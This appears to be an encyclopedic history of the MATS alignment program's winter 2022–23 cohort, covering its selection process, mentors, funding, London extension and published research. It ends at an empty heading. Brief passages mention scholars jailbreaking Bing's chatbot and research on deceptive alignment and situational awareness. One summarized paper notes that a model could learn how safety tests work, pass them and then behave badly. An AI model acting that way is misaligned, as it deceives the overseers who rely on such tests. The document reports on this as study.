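# The winter 2022–23 cohort of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS 3.0) and its London extension

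## How the cohort was selected, trained and supervised

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS; "ML" stands for machine learning) pairs people who want to enter that field with established researchers. The program was called SERI MATS until 2023, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran it jointly with a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Its third cohort, MATS 3.0, trained online in November and December 2022 and worked in Berkeley, California, in January and February 2023. Some of its scholars (MATS now says "fellows") went on to an extension phase, MATS 3.1, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy supported a London base for it.

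The organizers believed that experienced supervisors were scarcer than capable beginners, and in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, their call for the second cohort, they named mentor time as the limiting constraint. They thought that people learned alignment research faster by working one to one with a mentor than by reading alone, and that many potential researchers had the talent but lacked contacts, peers, money or an appetite for risk. So they gave mentors wide latitude over how the program ran and set applicants a difficult test, because they would rather turn away a strong candidate than admit a weak one. They also wanted to support many research agendas at once, since nobody knew which would work and a varied set was less likely to fail entirely.

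Two smaller cohorts came before the third. The first started in late 2021 with a six-week work trial in which one researcher, Evan Hubinger, mentored everyone. The second, in summer 2022, had 31 scholars and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. It combined five weeks online with eight in Berkeley.

### The announced program

Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) set out the plan for the third cohort in *SERI MATS Program* on October 8, 2022. Applications closed on October 24, decisions were due by November 2, and training was to start on November 7. The ideal candidate had the equivalent of an introductory AI safety course, had some technical research experience, preferably at postgraduate level, and strongly wanted a career in alignment. The organizers encouraged people who fell short of this to apply anyway.

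Kidd and colleagues planned six weeks of online training at 10 to 20 hours a week. They gave its last day as December 14 in one place and December 16 in another; only the later date, a Friday, completes six working weeks. The training would include an advanced alignment curriculum, reading lists from each mentor, and workshops on model-building and rationality. They also mentioned a remote "research sprint" but gave no dates for it. In the summer 2022 plan, the sprint was a two-week trial project to test the fit between scholar and mentor.

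Selected scholars would then work 40 hours a week in Berkeley for eight weeks, from January 3 to February 24. Mentors would choose the initial research directions, and scholars would by default take more control over time. There would be two or three seminars or workshops a week. Each scholar could expect one to two hours a week with a mentor, plus messages on Slack. That comes to 8 to 16 hours with a mentor over the eight weeks, compared with 320 hours of the scholar's own work, so the plan depended heavily on help from other scholars and staff.

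The stipend was $6,000 for completing the training and $16,000 for completing the Berkeley phase, the same sums as in the summer. SERI could not pay scholars itself, so the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaking fund, provided the money. Very promising applicants with other commitments could do the Berkeley phase at 20 hours a week, and exceptional ones might be allowed to do it online. After February 24, some scholars could continue for two more months in Berkeley or London if their mentors approved.

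### What "mentor-specific" selection meant

Candidates applied to a stream, a group of scholars working under one mentor on that mentor's agenda. Each stream could set its own application questions, and the organizers warned that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. Applicants could also propose an independent project, though the bar for these was probably higher.

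*Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* (2022) reproduces the fullest surviving set of application problems from this round, which comes from Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar's stream. Applicants had to attempt at least one of two hard problems. For the first, they chose a published proposal for aligning an AI and a concrete task, such as guarding a diamond vault, and described the training process in detail. They then took two or three arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, worked out what each implied for the proposal, and looked for loopholes. For one argument, they had to suggest a way around it and judge whether the fix would work.

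The second problem asked applicants to describe, ideally in pseudocode, an AI that would maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. They could assume an infinitely fast computer, and the AI did not have to pursue human values. They also had to write down every difficulty they noticed, including the ideas that failed. Hebbar explained that the question mainly tested the ability to think concretely. One further problem asked for a short summary of a long technical text, and another for an analysis of a disputed point about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, offered prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers.

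Hubinger's test was narrower, at least in the version posted in MATS's *Deceptive Alignment*. That version cites work he did after this cohort, so it comes from a later one and is only a guide to what he asked in 2022. Applicants summarized the main arguments of "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper Hubinger co-wrote, without using its terminology. The paper is about AI systems that acquire their own goals in training and may behave well only to get through it. Applicants also chose a prompt for a second essay, and one option was to say which of the paper's arguments was most likely wrong. A harder puzzle on deceptive alignment was optional.

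John Wentworth's questions are less well documented. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* (Drew, Gil and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective on the next cohort, reprints a few sample questions without attribution. One is whether "Bayesian expected utility maximizer" is a "True Name" for a generally powerful intelligence. "True Name" is Wentworth's term for a mathematical definition that still captures a concept under heavy optimization, so the question is probably his. If so, he wanted applicants to judge whether a piece of mathematics fits an idea, whereas Hubinger wanted them to restate and attack a known argument.

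Other mentors set different application tasks. *My SERI MATS Application*, an accepted applicant's answers from summer 2022, shows that Alex Gray asked applicants to name a risk from large language models, design a benchmark for it, and explain how to spend $10,000 on data. Leo Gao's questions in the same application were theoretical, about how to get a model to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe. Dan Hendrycks seems to have set a reading exercise, since an applicant's undated answer headed *SERI MATS* summarizes two installments of a series called "Pragmatic AI Safety". Mentors could also choose not to set any questions, as Owain Evans did in summer 2023.

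Mentors also had discretion after admission. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the computations inside neural networks), took more people into training than he took to Berkeley. Jay Bailey, one of the trainees he did not take, told Drew and colleagues that the process had been a good test of fit and that Nanda was "very clear that there's no shame in this". In the comments under *SERI MATS*, the April 2023 call for the next cohort, one reader had heard that many people in the past went no further than training and learned this only near its end, too late to make other plans. The same reader later attributed this impression to anecdotes about Nanda's winter stream, where most people supposedly did not move on. The comments were hearsay, but Bailey's account confirms that some trainees were cut, and the October announcement had reserved the Berkeley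 phase for "select scholars".

### How many scholars, and which mentors

MATS gives the size of the cohort as 58 scholars with 17 mentors, while a comment under the April 2023 call gives 57 scholars. It is unclear which phase either figure refers to, and the training and Berkeley phases had different numbers of people. The best clue is how MATS counted the next cohort. Drew and colleagues report 69 people in training and 60 in the research phase, and use 60 as the headline figure. If MATS counted the winter cohort the same way, 58 people reached the research phase and a larger number started online. Some of the 58 may still have worked remotely rather than in Berkeley, as ten of the 60 did the following summer.

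By MATS's figures, the number of scholars nearly doubled from the summer while the number of mentors more than doubled, so the average fell from about 4.4 scholars per mentor to 3.4. This is what one would expect from a program that regarded mentor time as its bottleneck, though the average doesn't show the size of individual streams.

The figure of 17 mentors looks firmer than it is. Kidd and colleagues named exactly 17 in October 2022:

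- Stuart Armstrong, Beth Barnes, Jesse Clifton, Andrew Critch, Owain Evans and Rebecca Gorman
- Vivek Hebbar, Dan Hendrycks, Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy, Victoria Krakovna and Neel Nanda
- Richard Ngo, Quintin Pope, Nate Soares, Alex Turner and John Wentworth

Lee Sharkey is not among the seventeen announced mentors, but Drew and colleagues list him, along with nine of the seventeen, as a mentor returning from the winter program. Adding him makes eighteen. Perhaps one of the announced mentors dropped out, which the program's rules allowed at any time, or MATS later took its total of seventeen from the announcement. Counting mentors is also awkward because Soares and Hebbar shared a stream.

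MATS records that Thomas Larsen worked under Soares that winter, so Soares took part. With the nine returning mentors, that confirms ten of the seventeen announced. The other seven (Armstrong, Barnes, Critch, Gorman, Kosoy, Ngo and Pope) are not on the list of returning mentors, which shows only that they did not come back in the summer. They may well have mentored in the winter.

### The Berkeley phase

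The program's own descriptions agree on its outline, and MATS confirms that it ran as planned, with six weeks online and two months in Berkeley. The April 2023 call, written within two months of the phase's end, describes the content in more detail. It lists workshops on automated research tools, technical writing and research strategy, and weekly lightning talks, which are short informal presentations by scholars. Scholars also ran their own study groups on mechanistic interpretability, linear algebra and learning theory. They met in the office to "jailbreak" Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, or persuade it to ignore its restrictions, and organized trips to Yosemite and San Francisco.

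The scholars did much of this themselves, and the announcement had not promised it in any detail. Less is on record about the planned elements. The organizers wrote in April that the next cohort would have seminars and workshops two or three times a week, "similar to" the winter's, which suggests that the winter sessions were roughly as frequent as planned. It is harder to establish how many hours mentors gave and how widely scholars followed the common curriculum. The following summer, about a quarter of trainees attended none of the shared discussion groups. Drew and colleagues attributed this to mentors who set their own reading and in some cases told scholars to give the common course low priority. The winter program was also divided between a shared curriculum and mentors' own lists, so something similar may have happened then.

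### Scholar Support

According to MATS, a new Scholar Support team worked with scholars one to one during the Berkeley phase, coaching them on their research and helping them when they were stuck. The team took no part in evaluating scholars. It did not appear in the October plan, in which Kidd and colleagues had promised help from "Technical Generalist" staff, who would act as teaching assistants and might assist with research mentorship.

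Kidd (2022) explained the reasoning behind that separation in *Air-gapping evaluation and support*, a short essay published eight days before the Berkeley phase was due to start. Kidd argued that evaluators, such as employers, examiners and grantmakers, work best when they are somewhat adversarial and have all the relevant facts, while supporters, such as counselors, need people to volunteer personal and unflattering facts. If what a supporter hears can reach an evaluator, anyone with a private difficulty has a reason to keep quiet and go without help. Kidd thought evaluators would find it hard to convince people that they wouldn't punish disclosure. He therefore wanted an "air gap" between the two roles, borrowing a computer security term for keeping a machine off any network. Different people would do the two jobs, and supporters would advertise confidentiality and keep to it, except where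 speaking up might prevent harm to others.

One reader disputed the premise, commenting that candidates in effective altruism, the movement from which much of the program's community came, were often very open with funders and hiring managers because both sides wanted a good decision. Kidd largely agreed but said there was still room for more support that was separate from evaluation. Linda Linsefors made a better case for the air gap. She had once told evaluators everything, but stopped because she never got the chance to correct a misunderstanding. She argued that the air gap is useful even when nobody is hostile, since an evaluator with little time can misread a true fact. She also pointed out that the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Kidd's model of a confidential service, was not air-gapped.

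The essay does not mention Scholar Support. Kidd said in the comments that it explained part of his current thinking about community health at MATS, so it is evidence of the organizers' reasoning that winter, not a plan for the team. A year later, Drew and colleagues made the connection to Scholar Support explicit. They argued that because mentors decided whether scholars progressed within MATS and might also give their opinion to outside funders, a scholar in difficulty could be reluctant to tell a mentor. They added that mentors had only an hour or two a week, which tended to go on technical questions, and that a good researcher does not necessarily give good advice on careers or productivity.

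After the summer 2023 program, the Scholar Support staff decided to relax the strict confidentiality rule. They thought it plausible that complete confidentiality was wasting useful information, since mentors would benefit from knowing how their scholars were doing and coaches could help more if they knew what the mentors wanted. For winter 2023–24, they planned to help manage the research as well, and to give mentors summaries of each scholar's progress and obstacles with the scholar's consent.

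## Funding, the London extension and the separation from Stanford

Most of the traceable money for the third cohort came from Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In November 2022 it granted $2,047,268 to BERI, SERI's nonprofit partner. It also made three grants totaling $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, another nonprofit that worked with SERI on the program. It funded the London extension separately, through a $245,000 grant in April 2023 to Conjecture, a London AI company (Open Philanthropy, *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*, 2023).

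### What the cohort cost

The three sums total $3,830,268, or about $66,000 for each of the 58 scholars. Without the London money, which helped only those who went on to the extension, the average is about $62,000. The real cost per scholar could easily be $20,000 higher, and could also be much lower.

The largest uncertainty is who paid the stipends. A scholar who completed both phases earned $22,000, so 58 of them would have earned $1,276,000. The October 2022 announcement named the Long-Term Future Fund as the source. If the fund did pay, the stipends were in addition to Open Philanthropy's grants, and the cost rises to about $88,000 per scholar. However, AI Safety Support may have paid them instead. It paid the stipends a year later, and its $1,538,000 would have covered 58 full stipends with about $260,000 left over. Open Philanthropy did not itemize the grants, so it is impossible to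 tell from the amounts who paid.

Grants also differ from spending. In 2024, its first year of operating as a separate nonprofit, MATS took in $6.3 million and spent $2.9 million, according to tax data republished by the website Siviq. Some of the November 2022 money may also have paid for later work. Open Philanthropy gave BERI only $428,942 for the fourth cohort, which was about the same size as the third. Leftover money could explain part of that drop, but AI Safety Support received a separate grant for the fourth cohort, and the program was short of funds that summer, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmakers also helped pay for the fourth cohort, and the third may have had donors besides Open Philanthropy.

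The figure of 58 scholars probably also excludes those who stopped after training, who cost money too. If 70 people started, for example, the average would be about $55,000 each.

The cost per scholar may have risen only modestly between the two cohorts, although the second looks much cheaper if only Open Philanthropy's funding is counted. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* gives a total of $1,008,127 for the second cohort, or about $32,500 for each of its 31 scholars. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) lists a further $316,000 for the program in June 2022, which brings the figure to about $43,000. An October 2022 grant for a London extension, probably for the same cohort, would bring it to about $57,000.

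### How the extension worked

Two months is a short time to finish a research project. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which covers a later cohort, reports that almost all the scholars wanted to extend because they had only just built up momentum and were far from publishable results. Their main program had lasted ten weeks, two more than the Berkeley phase in early 2023.

The organizers planned MATS 3.1 as two more months for scholars whose mentors approved, but it is hard to establish what happened. The April 2023 grant shows that Open Philanthropy expected a London extension and paid Conjecture to support it, but the grant entry doesn't include the number of scholars, the dates or the office address. The Berkeley phase ended on February 24, so either the London phase began at least five weeks later or Conjecture started it before the award. Conjecture had used an earlier MATS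 grant for office space and operations, and this one probably paid for the same things. It is unclear whether scholars in London also had coaching, or whether they had to find their own funding to stay on.

The fourth cohort's extension is much better documented. It ran from September 18, 2023 to January 1, 2024, roughly twice as long as the one planned for the winter cohort. Of the 33 scholars who applied, MATS accepted 25 (the later retrospective counts 26). Sixteen worked in London, two stayed in Berkeley and seven worked remotely. MATS based its decisions mainly on three things:

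- the mentor's endorsement
- the grade given to a written research plan, in which scholars described the risk they wanted to reduce and how their project would help
- whether the scholar had secured outside funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy

The funding requirement was partly a check on quality, since someone outside MATS also had to judge the work. Scholars still met with their mentors, though usually less often. Staff ran daily check-ins and offered coaching on careers and productivity. There were also seminars and workshops, mostly for the London group.

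Mentor approval is the only one of these conditions that the organizers had announced for MATS 3.1. If the same share of the winter cohort had gone to London, about 15 scholars would have been there. That is only a guess, since a shorter extension with a different host could have attracted a very different number.

### Was it the first in London?

In October 2022, Open Philanthropy made a grant of $457,380 to extend "a MATS cohort that started in Berkeley" (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, 2022). This was probably the summer 2022 cohort, which had just spent eight weeks in Berkeley, rather than the third cohort, which had not yet started, even online.

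A second piece of evidence is Conjecture's statement, in a November 23 review of its first eight months, that it was "fiscally sponsoring a SERI MATS London cohort" (Conjecture, 2022). This means that it received and managed money on the cohort's behalf. The winter scholars were then in their third week of online training, and the Berkeley phase was more than a month away. If a London cohort was already at work, it must have come from an earlier round.

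Conjecture was possibly describing an arrangement for the coming spring, and Open Philanthropy may have written loosely about a cohort that was going to start in Berkeley. In that case, both Conjecture grants paid for MATS 3.1, and the third cohort's total rises to about $4.29 million, or $74,000 per scholar. The April 2023 entry makes this less likely, because Open Philanthropy specified the third cohort's extension there and described the grant as following its October support, without suggesting that it added money to the same project.

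MATS probably ran a London cohort before MATS 3.1, but this is unconfirmed. MATS numbers its extensions after the cohort they follow, so an extension of the summer 2022 cohort would be MATS 2.1. A dated account by a summer scholar who worked in London that autumn would confirm the earlier cohort.

### Why London

Immigration rules were probably a large part of the reason for holding the extension in London. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* explains that foreign scholars can typically stay in the United States for only three months at a time, but could get a visa for up to six months of independent research in London. A scholar who arrived for the start of the winter cohort's Berkeley phase had used more than seven weeks of the three months by its end, which left too little time for another two months in California. The retrospective also mentions the chance to stay with other members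 of the cohort and easier contact with mentors in or near British time zones.

Conjecture had its own reasons to help. It had formed in March 2022 and had just finished running Refine, an incubator for independent alignment researchers with five participants. The company judged that Refine had failed to produce radically different research agendas and decided not to repeat it in the foreseeable future. But it called its support for other organizations' programs a "bright spot" and saw serious interest in building up alignment research in London. It cautioned that bringing people into the field was not direct progress on alignment.

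The extension later moved to a more permanent home at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research office. LISA opened in September 2023, the month the fourth cohort's extension began, and all sixteen of that cohort's London scholars worked there. If MATS 3.1 kept to its planned two months, it ended well before then.

Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who founded LISA, argued that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. They also thought it had many capable people who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. Both points were at least partly true in early 2023 too. They also cited the British government's interest in AI safety, but this applies less well to early 2023, since the government's AI safety summit did not take place until November.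 Their account is not an independent view of why MATS chose London, because they were making the case for their own office and their team included Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who ran MATS.

In spring 2024, LISA invoiced extension scholars individually, which created extra administrative work for everyone. Of the scholars who had signed up to work at its office, 58% came regularly and 17% rarely or never.

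### From SERI MATS to MATS Research

The program dropped Stanford's name between June and October 2023. In April, the organizers still advertised the next cohort as SERI MATS. Open Philanthropy used SERI's name that month in the Conjecture grant and again in June in the grant to BERI for the fourth cohort. The June wording is weaker evidence, because Open Philanthropy reused much the same description from one grant to the next. By October 20, when applications opened for winter 2023–24, the organizers were calling the program "MATS (previously SERI MATS)". The next day Kidd edited the *MATS Program* topic page on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong. Its description calls the program "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and leaves out Stanford.

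By November, the grant descriptions also no longer mentioned Stanford. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) lists $2,641,368 for BERI's collaboration with AI Safety Support. Earlier entries had named SERI as BERI's partner.

None of these documents gives a reason for the change. SERI could not pay scholars itself, but BERI and the other partners had already found ways around that, so it may not have been the reason. The grants that Open Philanthropy listed for the second, third and fourth cohorts went to BERI, AI Safety Support and Conjecture, not to Stanford. Dropping the Stanford name therefore need not have changed how the money moved.

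Leaving BERI was the bigger financial step. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI was the program's fiscal sponsor until 2024. The 2024 tax return of the new nonprofit, MATS Research, lists California as its legal domicile and 2023 as its year of formation, and shows that it had no assets at the start of 2024. BERI sent it $1,000 on January 29, 2024, presumably to test the transfer, and another $1,499,000 by early June. That month, Open Philanthropy also began to fund it directly. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists two grants totaling $3,382,029, and MATS's own accounts show the same sum arriving in two payments, $3 million in June and the rest in November.

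The program had dropped Stanford's name by October 2023, but it didn't start receiving and spending money as a separate organization until 2024. The people in charge stayed the same. Kidd and Smith had co-written the announcement for the third cohort, and the 2024 tax return lists them as co-executive directors, under a board of three unpaid members. The return also reports one office and two employees in Europe, and $133,191 of spending there. That matches the spring 2024 retrospective, which describes a two-person research management team in London.

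The name has since changed again, to "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security", according to Kidd's March 2026 edit of GreaterWrong's *MATS Program*. MATS now offers 12-week research fellowships at its offices in Berkeley and London, so London hosts the main program as well as the extension. Fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research. Applications for the autumn 2026 cohort have closed.

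## The research that scholars published

MATS credits eight papers to the winter 2022–23 cohort. Other work by its scholars appears in alumni profiles, acknowledgements and forum posts. A fair rule is to count a paper or post as the cohort's if its acknowledgements, its authors or MATS's alumni pages link it to the cohort or its extension. This rule is easy to apply but sometimes misclassifies work.

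The cohort's research, as counted here, excludes one discovery from that winter that reached the general press. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, by Rumbelow and Watkins, describes strings that GPT models struggled to repeat or answered bizarrely. It dates the work to January 2023 at SERI MATS, when the third cohort was in Berkeley, but MATS's profile *Jessica Rumbelow* places the original post in an "Autumn 2022 Cohort". Rumbelow and Watkins were probably on an extension of the summer program. That would fit the earlier London cohort that the grant records suggest, although the profile gives no location.

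The rule also covers a paper that may belong to a later cohort. MATS lists "Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition", by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, among the eight, but Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, nearly five months after the Berkeley phase ended. The eight don't include "The Reversal Curse", though MATS praises it elsewhere on the same page as a notable result by one of the cohort's alumni.

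### The Reversal Curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model that learns "A is B" in training doesn't also learn "B is A". For example, a model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", about a made-up person, often answers correctly when asked who Daphne Barrington is. But when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", it is no more likely to produce her name than a random one.

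The main experiment used invented celebrities so that the facts could not already be in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first. They added another 30 facts in both orders, as a hint that such facts are reversible, and wrote every fact in 30 wordings. Then they tested the models with questions in new wordings.

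For facts that gave the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model found the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. For facts that gave the name first, it found the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0.0% of the time. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name.

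To check whether models had learned a little about the reverse direction even when they couldn't give the right answer, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name, in three training runs for each of four model sizes. None of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, and in eleven the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. A larger dataset, other training settings and a different model family, Meta's Llama, did not help either. But models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the failure lies in what they retain from training.

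The pattern was similar with instructions. Llama models trained on "Answer this question with that answer" got over 80% of new cases right, compared with under 7% when the training instructions put the answer before the question.

The evidence from real people is weaker. In a test on a thousand celebrities, GPT-4 identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even when one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each fact appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models without that kind of training showed the same gap.

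Berglund and colleagues suggested an explanation but did not test it. A training step on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but nothing in that step rewards the model for producing A after B. Later work suggests that the training method matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, against 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact in the reversed copy. With the same computing power, these models did far better than ordinary ones on reversal tasks.

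So the curse occurs in ordinary left-to-right training, but it is not a fixed limit of language models. It may be hard to notice in practice, because a large enough dataset contains well-known facts in both orders, though often not rare ones. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) still used the original invented celebrities a year later. All these experiments used models that are now several generations old, so they don't show how often the strongest models of 2026 fail on rare facts.

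Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered the effect while working on a companion paper, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023). That paper is about whether a model can act on information from its training that is absent from the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned models on a description of a test, with no worked examples, and the models could then pass it. This matters for safety because a model that had learned from its training how safety tests work could behave well in them and badly afterwards. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) presents the result as part of a growing effort to measure situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. A 2024 benchmark of situational awareness has more than 13,000 questions.

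Both papers are linked to the winter cohort through Asa Cooper Strickland, as MATS spells the name. Owain Evans, one of the cohort's mentors, managed the Reversal Curse project.

### Finding features in individual neurons

Neel Nanda supervised Wes Gurnee in MATS 3.0. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), they and their colleagues studied where a language model represents a "feature", a property of text that a person would recognize, such as being in French. A feature might have its own neuron. But a model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it may also use the same neurons to represent many features. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes single neurons hard to interpret.

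The researchers used a method called sparse probing. They collected text with and without a given feature, recorded the activity of the model's neurons, and trained a simple classifier to detect the feature from the activity of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the classifier uses only the single most informative neuron. If the score is poor at k = 1 but good at k = 5, the information is probably spread over several neurons.

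They scored each classifier by F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of its detections that are correct and R is the share of real cases it finds. Both must be high for a classifier to score well. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They found both kinds of representation. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond almost only to one context, such as French text or Go code. When the researchers fixed a French neuron at zero, the smallest model's prediction error on French rose by 8%, while its error on other text barely changed. The same intervention raised the error by only 0.2% in the largest model, where each neuron matters less because there are about 524,000 of them instead of 12,000.

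Gurnee and colleagues searched the early layers for neurons that each responded to one of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to either word alone. Many neurons seemed to fit, but when the researchers ran more text through the model, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Yet the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition between neurons in a real language model rather than a toy one.

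A high score can be misleading. One neuron detected research paper titles with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score. Superposition is also hard to distinguish from composition. A classifier for living female soccer players might need three neurons simply because the model represents "living", "female" and "soccer player" separately. The classifiers also find only correlations, so experiments like the one on the French neuron were necessary.

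All seven models came from one family and were trained on the same data, and the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023. The authors expected their basic findings to hold for GPT-4 but did not test this. They also argued that trying to remove superposition from models would probably hide it or make the models uncompetitive, and that the early layers were perhaps the best place to intervene. Gurnee now works on a related problem at Anthropic, extracting circuits (the mechanisms behind particular computations) from frontier models. By MATS's 2026 count, the paper had 331 citations, which suggests that it has been useful but does not show that its findings have been replicated.

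### Steering a model by adding a vector

Alex Turner's stream tried to change a model's behavior without retraining it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this using only a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers run the model on both prompts, record the activations at a chosen layer and subtract one from the other. The difference is the steering vector. When a user enters a new prompt, they add a multiple of this vector at the same layer and let the model carry on:

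new activations = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h comes from the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ come from the contrasting pair, and c sets the strength of the steering. Given "I hate you because", an unmodified GPT-2 model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

That example is the best of three attempts, so the systematic tests are more informative. With a "wedding" vector at the best layer, over 90% of the model's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% normally. The vector had almost no effect on a test of general knowledge. Later tests used two newer models, Meta's OPT and LLaMA-3:

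| Measure | Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative film reviews continued positively | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% |
| Negative film reviews continued positively | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Positive film reviews continued negatively | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% |
| Positive film reviews continued negatively | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% | 26.8% |

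Steering clearly worked, but it had only a small effect on toxicity in LLaMA-3 and made reviews less fluent. Turner and colleagues claimed the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but they were comparing steering on LLaMA-3 with a rival method, PREADD, on OPT. On OPT, PREADD succeeded more often than steering, 62.4% of the time, although its text was much less fluent.

Users of the method also have to choose the layer and the strength, and they need access to the model's internal activations, which companies generally don't offer. Some vectors don't work. In the early GPT-2 experiments, for example, adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced text that wasn't very loving.

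Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, two of the scholars credited with this stream's work, also helped study a network that solves mazes. According to MATS's summary, they and their colleagues found eleven channels that tracked the goal's location, and they could partly control where the network went by changing those channels. The maze paper and the language-model paper both use the idea that a simple edit to a network's internal state can redirect its behavior.

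Steering became an active area of research. Rimsky and colleagues computed their vectors by averaging over many pairs of examples, and reported that these could alter Llama 2's behavior even after fine-tuning. By 2026, reliability had become the main concern. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues for activation engineering and notes that the method needs little compute or data and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But the paper focuses on why steering vectors are unreliable and where linear approximations fail, which casts some doubt on Turner and colleagues' hypothesis that a concept such as love versus hate corresponds to roughly the same direction across many inputs.

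### Theoretical work

At least one forum post can be traced to John Wentworth's stream. Hänni wrote it on behalf of a four-person team in MATS 3.0 and two outside collaborators, and MATS's page *Kay Kozaronek* confirms that one of the four belonged to the cohort. The post proposes finding a concept inside a model without labeled examples by writing down how the concept should behave and then searching for something in the model that behaves that way.

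The inspiration was a 2022 method by Collin Burns and colleagues for finding what a model represents as true. If p is the probability that a statement is true and q the probability that its negation is true, then p and q should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The method searches for a feature that keeps the following penalty small across many statements:

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

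The second term rules out a feature that always gives 0.5, which would satisfy the first. Hänni wanted to do the same for other concepts. For example, a feature representing truth should also follow the rules of logic, and one representing the future value of a situation should equal the value of the best option the model considers there.

The difficulty is finding constraints that only the intended concept satisfies. Hänni pointed out that the expected value of any quantity would satisfy the constraints on a model's preferences between gambles. If a model kept track of the expected number of apples, the search might pick out that number instead of the model's preferences. The team had not run the new experiments when the post appeared, and Hänni warned that the framework might lead to nothing in practice.

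Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson contributed to a more finished piece of theory about forecasts that influence the events they predict. Forecasters are often scored by rules that reward honesty. If you believe an event has a 70% chance, you get the best expected score by saying 70%. This no longer holds when the forecast changes the outcome.

If the chance of an event is 40% plus 0.4 times the announced probability, and the penalty is the squared error, an expert who announces two-thirds is exactly right and has an expected penalty of about 0.22. Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 80% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.20, so the expert does better with a false forecast. According to the abstract on MATS's page, the researchers proved that some scoring rules make the expert's best forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one if there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's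 influence is limited. This is impossible with more than two outcomes.

MATS's profile of Marius Hobbhahn, who was in Evan Hubinger's stream, mentions forum posts on maximum data dimension and double descent. In double descent, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit its training data, and then falls again. MATS classes the posts as mechanistic interpretability but gives no findings, so the profile shows what Hobbhahn worked on but gives little evidence of its value.

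The main result for Jesse Hoogland was a change of direction. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training while he was in MATS 3.0 and the 3.1 extension. He then helped organize two conferences that led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. The agenda did not begin with a finished paper from the program. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. Neural networks are such models, so their number of parameters is a poor guide to their effective complexity.

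### The other papers and the typical scholar

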